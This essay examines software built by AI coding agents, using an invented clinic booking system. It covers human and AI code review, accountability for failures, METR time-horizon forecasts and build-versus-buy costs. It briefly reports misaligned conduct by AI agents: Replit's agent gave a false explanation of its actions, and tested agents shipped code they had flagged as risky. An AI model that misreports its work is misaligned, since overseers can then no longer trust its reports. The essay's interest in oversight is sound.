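The company can reduce these risks by sorting changes by what they can damage. Osmani suggests considering what happens if the code breaks, how long it will be in use and how many people need to understand it. For a booking system, a person should review any change to access rules, payments, patient matching or the database structure, however short. A program can apply most of this rule by checking which files a change touches, which is safer than relying on the agent's description of its own work. An engineer could also review a random tenth of the automatic releases to estimate how often the sorting goes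 wrong.

He and colleagues similarly recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. Many changes at the company they studied already skipped human review, and approvals without comment may have hidden how little attention reviewers gave the rest.

### Whether AI can review what AI writes

AI can also review code when people can't read it fast enough. Osmani has agents sort the incoming pull requests on his projects, and says this has changed how he spends his time. GitHub's Copilot has done more than 60 million reviews, and an agent takes part in over a fifth of reviews on the site. AI reviewers can work continuously, and their capacity can grow with the amount of code. But AI doesn't yet control most of the release process. In the JetBrains survey, 48.8% of organisations used AI for some part of building, testing or releasing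 software, but only 8% ran it directly inside a build or test.

There is little good evidence on how many faults AI reviewers catch in ordinary work. Researchers are only beginning to evaluate these reviewers, according to He and colleagues. Cherny's praise for Claude's reviews comes from the company that sells Claude. ABSENTIA looked only for missing access checks, and Calò and colleagues tested AI judges only on web-page labels, so their results can't show how often an AI reviewer would find the outdated reminder.

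At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI review spread and human review shrank, but the share of changes that were reverted didn't rise. This is mildly encouraging, though the revert rate doesn't measure how many faults the AI reviewers caught.

A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one missed. Suppose the tests let 100 faults through, a person catches 60 of them, and an AI reviewer working alone would also catch 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, the AI will catch 60% of the 40 faults that the person missed, and 16 will get past both reviewers. If the AI misses the same faults as the person, all 40 will get past them.

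The overlap may be especially large when the same model writes and reviews the code, because the remaining faults are the ones it missed while writing. Yet some of these faults come from poor attention rather than lack of knowledge. The agents that Deng and colleagues tested, for example, delivered code they had identified as risky. A fresh session asked only to look for problems could probably catch many of those faults. A reviewing agent from another vendor might catch more, since Kraishan found large differences between vendors' agents. Neither idea is proven, but a team could easily test both by planting known faults in its own code and counting how many each reviewer finds.

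Using a different model to review the code doesn't help when both models lack the same information. No agent can tell that the fee loophole matters to this clinic if nobody has written down the policy. A receptionist who tried the feature for five minutes might spot the problem without reading any code.

Human reviewers don't have a strong record either. AI has found flaws in PHP that years of human review missed. An AI reviewer may well do better than an overloaded engineer who would have approved a change without comment. Human attention is probably most useful on changes where the right answer depends on what the organisation wants.

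### Who answers for a failure

Suppose the reminder fault goes live and 40 patients arrive on the wrong day. The clinic may face legal claims, and it also has to decide internally who phones the patients, who repairs the program and who makes sure it doesn't happen again. Candidates include the manager who asked for the feature, the engineer who approved the change and the person who decided such changes didn't need review.

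An engineer who had 25 changes to approve in a day and no time to read them had less control over the result than whoever set the output target and decided how many reviewers to hire. Many teams would still look first at the engineer, whose name is on the approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the official measure of success counted the extra pull requests but not the decline in human review. An executive who answers for the increase in pull requests should also have to answer for the decline in review.

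When a change goes live without human review, the sensible person to hold responsible is whoever owns the rule that let it through. That person needs the authority to tighten the rule and stop a release. Without a clear owner, a problem can stay unsolved for a long time, as the flaw in PHP did.

An agent can't take over this role. It can explain what it did, but the explanation may be false, as Replit's was, and the agent faces no consequences if patients are hurt. It can make the owner's job much easier by recording which model wrote each change, which tests ran and who approved it. Teams reported to JetBrains that they have difficulty tracking which changes came from AI.

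A small clinic may have nobody who can read code. It could buy its booking system from a company that employs reviewers, or pay a developer to check the risky changes. For the other changes, the manager can try each new feature on a test site with an invented patient, ask the receptionists to look for ways to avoid a late fee, and keep the old version running until they stop finding any.

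## Which difficulties are likely to last

The difficulties are easier to forecast when sorted by cause, because the cause of a difficulty is a clue to what would remove it. A forecast for a whole job, such as "security" or "deployment", isn't very useful, because each of the clinic's nine jobs mixes work that agents will soon do with work that may stay with people.

### Five causes of difficulty

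| Cause | What would remove it | A finding that tests this |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have no interface they can use | Companies build one | Karpathy spent most of his time on browser settings in 2025, and a year later Stripe Projects let agents open such accounts themselves |
| Nobody stated the requirement | Better defaults for general rules, and questions to the staff for local ones | One sentence about SOC 2 brought in most of the missing controls, but still no way to remove a former employee's account |
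| The result is costly to verify | A cheap check that people can trust | With an elasticity of 0.25, extra code hardly replaced the effort at later stages |
| Opponents adapt | Nothing, for as long as there are opponents | About a month after the October fixes for PHP, there was a new way to reopen the old attack path |
| Institutions give authority and liability to people | New laws, contracts or company rules | One company let the share of changes reviewed by a person fall from 89% to 68%, but no contract can free a software maker from liability to an injured patient in the EU |

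Missing interfaces, which are accidental difficulties in Brooks's sense, will probably disappear first, because hosting and payment companies earn money by removing them.

Unstated requirements will remain a problem, though a smaller one. Encrypting stored files is a good idea almost everywhere, so a model can learn to do it unasked. But some rules differ between clinics, such as whether receptionists may read patients' reasons for visiting, and the staff will still have to say which rule applies.

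Verification is easy in a migration like Mistral's, where developers can compare the new program's output with the old one's, but harder for a clinic's new booking form, which has no earlier version to compare against. Security is harder still, because attackers adapt to every improvement and can buy the same models as the clinic.

Companies can let a program handle their own approvals whenever they like, but only legislators or courts can change legal liability, and that usually takes years.

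Many problems have several causes. The late-fee loophole, for example, combines an unwritten policy, a fault that reviewers can easily miss, and patients who have a reason to look for it. Addressing only one of these would help but would not be enough.

### Task horizons and the case for rapid removal

The strongest evidence that agents will soon do much more comes from METR's time horizons. METR gives AI systems a large set of software tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

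*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimates from METR's data that the 50% horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% interval: 102 to 154 days). At that rate, it grows about sevenfold every year. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of four minutes, and a model from April 2026 had one of 17.4 hours. Growth was slower from 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

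Malo and colleagues extended two trend lines to estimate when the horizon would reach a skilled person's working week (40 hours), month (167 hours) and year (2,000 hours).

| Task length and success rate | Trend since 2023 | Trend since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A week, 50% | December 2026 | November 2027 |
| A month, 50% | September 2027 | November 2028 |
| A month, 80% | September 2028 | August 2030 |
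| A year, 80% | January 2030 | August 2032 |

They call these dates extrapolations, not forecasts, but people who relied on such trends have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. When Malo and colleagues fitted a line only to models released before February 2025, all eight leading models that came later exceeded it, and the typical one had a horizon 3.6 times as long as the line predicted. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the January forecasts for software were much too conservative.

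The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

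Patel points out that AI failed at four-digit addition in 2023 and has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Mathematics suits AI because a proof can be checked, and Patel thinks AI research is similar because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works. He expects automated research to improve AI so quickly that its remaining weaknesses disappear.

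He also cites evidence that this has begun. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the increase. This evidence is hard to assess from outside because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published. Much of what it removed had several plausible interpretations, according to the report.

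If Patel is right, agents will soon design forms, test security and plan servers as well as the best specialists. An agent could then interview the clinic's receptionists, watch patients use the form and propose all 20 access rules by the end of the day. But the two owners would still have to settle their disagreement about the rules, attackers would have such agents too, and a court would still hold the clinic liable.

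### What 50% success means for a service

A horizon of 17.4 hours refers to the time a person would need for a task, not how long a model can work unattended. The model may be much faster, but it can't necessarily do everything a person does in that time. The same April model had an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours, and a clinic needs a much higher success rate than 80%. If a release takes ten tasks and each has an independent 80% chance of going right, all ten go right only about 11% of the time.

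Those odds matter less if failures are easy to detect. An agent that succeeds half the time can retry whenever a test fails, and seven independent attempts give it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again, but retrying still helps a lot. Without a reliable test, nobody knows which attempt to keep. The same model could therefore be almost reliable at moving the clinic's old appointments into a new database, where a program can compare every row, and unreliable at improving the reminder texts.

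The horizons are also less exact than the figures suggest:

- In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.
- The interval for the model that changed Cotra's mind ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.
- The 17.4 hours lies beyond the 16 hours up to which METR considers its measurements reliable.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

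However, the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth since GPT-4 look less impressive, but the later growth looks more impressive because the horizon kept doubling at least as fast even though each doubling was harder.

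AI seems to perform far worse on work inside companies than on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the extrapolations convert scores on a general index of AI capability into METR's hours, and the companies may define success differently. But an error in the conversion would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33.

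### Verifiable work, open-ended work and slow organisations

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. Kapoor and Narayanan also compared software work to a sandwich, and all three are founding an organisation to study what slows AI's effects, so they have a stake in this view.

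METR has since found something similar. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that need judgment. Progress on some abilities continued exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had found large gains on other tasks, so it had no obvious reason to play down the models' abilities.

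According to Newsroom America, one reason for the gap is that companies train models by rewarding success on tasks that a program can score, such as coding and mathematics. This method is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. For example, finding out whether a booking form suits anxious patients means watching a few dozen people over several weeks.

Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep questions. For software, this suggests turning open-ended work into verifiable work wherever possible. The clinic's table of 20 access rules did this, since anyone can derive 39 tests from it. But a person had to fill in the table first, and nobody can write a similar table for the requirement "patients find this easy".

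Patel also concedes that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which he says makes them less productive at work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). A new receptionist learns within a few months which doctor always runs late and which patients need a call instead of a text. An agent knows these things only if somebody writes them down or gives it access to the records that show them.

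Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects on society more than its capabilities do. For the clinic's system, the maker of the patient-record system may take weeks to approve a connection, and a SOC 2 Type 2 report has to cover several months of evidence. Stronger models don't shorten either wait. But Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as permanent. They say people often note that clinical trials take years without going on to ask whether trials could be faster. Similarly, the record company could approve connections automatically after a standard test. Such delays will last as long as the people in charge prefer to keep them, sometimes for good reasons.

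Forecasts of how soon AI could do everything differ widely, even among people close to the field. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

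They disagree mainly about the second step of Patel's argument. For AI research to speed itself up dramatically, better models would have to use a fixed supply of computers and data ever more efficiently, and this loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

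Even Erdil's forecast implies that software work will change within the career of a developer who is 30 now (and would be 44 in 2040). For the clinic, the range of dates matters less than it seems, because missing interfaces are disappearing on either forecast, and neither implies that attackers will give up or that courts will stop holding clinics liable. The forecasts differ most on unstated requirements and costly checks, where a more capable agent could ask better questions and need less supervision.

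### Building or buying the booking system

Forecasts can't be checked until their dates arrive, but purchases can be observed now. If agents had removed the hard parts of software, many customers would stop paying for products and build their own. Malo and colleagues set out the comparison a customer has to make. Over a given number of months, the cost of buying is

*C*(buy) = Σ*p* + *I* + *A* + *S*

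where *p* is the monthly price, *I* the cost of connecting the product to other systems, *A* administration and *S* the cost of being locked in to the supplier. The cost of building is

*C*(build) = *B* + *V* + *M* + Σ(*h* + *m*) + λ*F*

where *B* is the cost of writing the software, *V* of verifying it and *M* of moving to it. Each month adds hosting (*h*) and maintenance (*m*), and λ*F* is the expected cost of failures. Building makes sense if *C*(build) + Δ is less than *C*(buy), where Δ stands for things that are hard to price, such as trust and convenience. Malo and colleagues offer the formulas as a list of what to measure, and haven't measured the terms.

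Invented figures for the clinic show how the terms interact. Suppose it could buy a booking system for $300 a month, or $10,800 over three years. Connecting it to the record system costs $1,500, administering it costs $1,200 and later switching to another supplier costs $1,500, which brings the total to $15,000. The next table gives the cost of building over the same three years, assuming a 5% chance of a data leak that would cost the clinic $60,000.

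| Cost of building | People write the code | An agent writes the code | The agent also halves checking and maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (*B*) | $20,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Verifying (*V*) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Moving to it (*M*) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Hosting (*h*) | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Maintenance (*m*) | $7,200 | $7,200 | $3,600 |
| Expected failures (λ*F*) | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
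| Total | $37,000 | $17,500 | $11,900 |

The agent cuts the total cost of building by more than half, but buying is still $2,500 cheaper, and making the code free would save only another $500. Building becomes the cheaper option only when verification and maintenance also cost less. Even then, owners who would pay $4,000 to have a supplier they can phone at six in the morning (Δ = $4,000) should still buy.

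If the clinic skipped verification and maintenance, building would cost $3,300 plus the expected cost of failures. A receptionist's afternoon project would then be cheaper for the clinic as long as the chance of the $60,000 leak stayed below 19.5%. But the formula counts only the clinic's costs, and most of the harm from a leak falls on patients.

A software supplier can spread the cost of its checks over many customers. If it spends $200,000 a year on reviews, security and audits for 500 clinics, each clinic's share is $400 a year. Suppliers use agents too, so their prices may fall along with the cost of building software.

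The Craft suite shows how far writing code can outpace making it ready for use. In 12 days of public development this autumn, its contributors produced 2.6 million lines of code for 12 applications meant to compete with products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. At least 61% of the commits credited an AI tool. According to the project's own roadmaps, the typical application was 50% ready for real work.

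### What customers have done so far

In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, cited by Malo and colleagues, 32% of respondents said their organisation had already passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could make the equivalent with coding agents. The survey had 1,719 responses from 97 countries. The purchase could be a whole product or a single feature, so a company that skipped one small feature counts the same as one that replaced its accounting system. The survey also didn't check whether the home-made tools worked or how much money suppliers lost.

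A survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, suggests that most in-house tools are small. Among 13,338 respondents who build software in-house, 77.3% said they make small scripts and 63.0% said they make tools for their own team, but only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid supplier.

National figures show no move away from buying software. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of American software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures don't contradict the McKinsey survey, because they end before the survey and before the strongest agents came out. They also measure in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so a team that uses agents to build twice as much for the same salaries doesn't raise the in-house share.

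Software publishers in the United States had about 653,000 employees in August 2026, close to the peak of 664,000 in November 2022. This may be because customers are paying mainly for things other than code, or because they have not yet reacted to AI-written code.

Malo and colleagues expect narrow, standalone tools such as screen recorders to be replaced before large, regulated or closely connected systems. A clinic's booking system is regulated and closely connected, so it would be replaced later. They suggest repeating the survey of in-house builders by 2028 to see whether the share replacing suppliers has risen above 18.6%, and checking by 2031 whether the most exposed suppliers have lost revenue or had to cut prices. If agents keep improving and neither happens, the strong version of their warning is wrong. Falling prices would be harder to interpret, because suppliers might cut them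 when their own costs drop, even if no customers leave.
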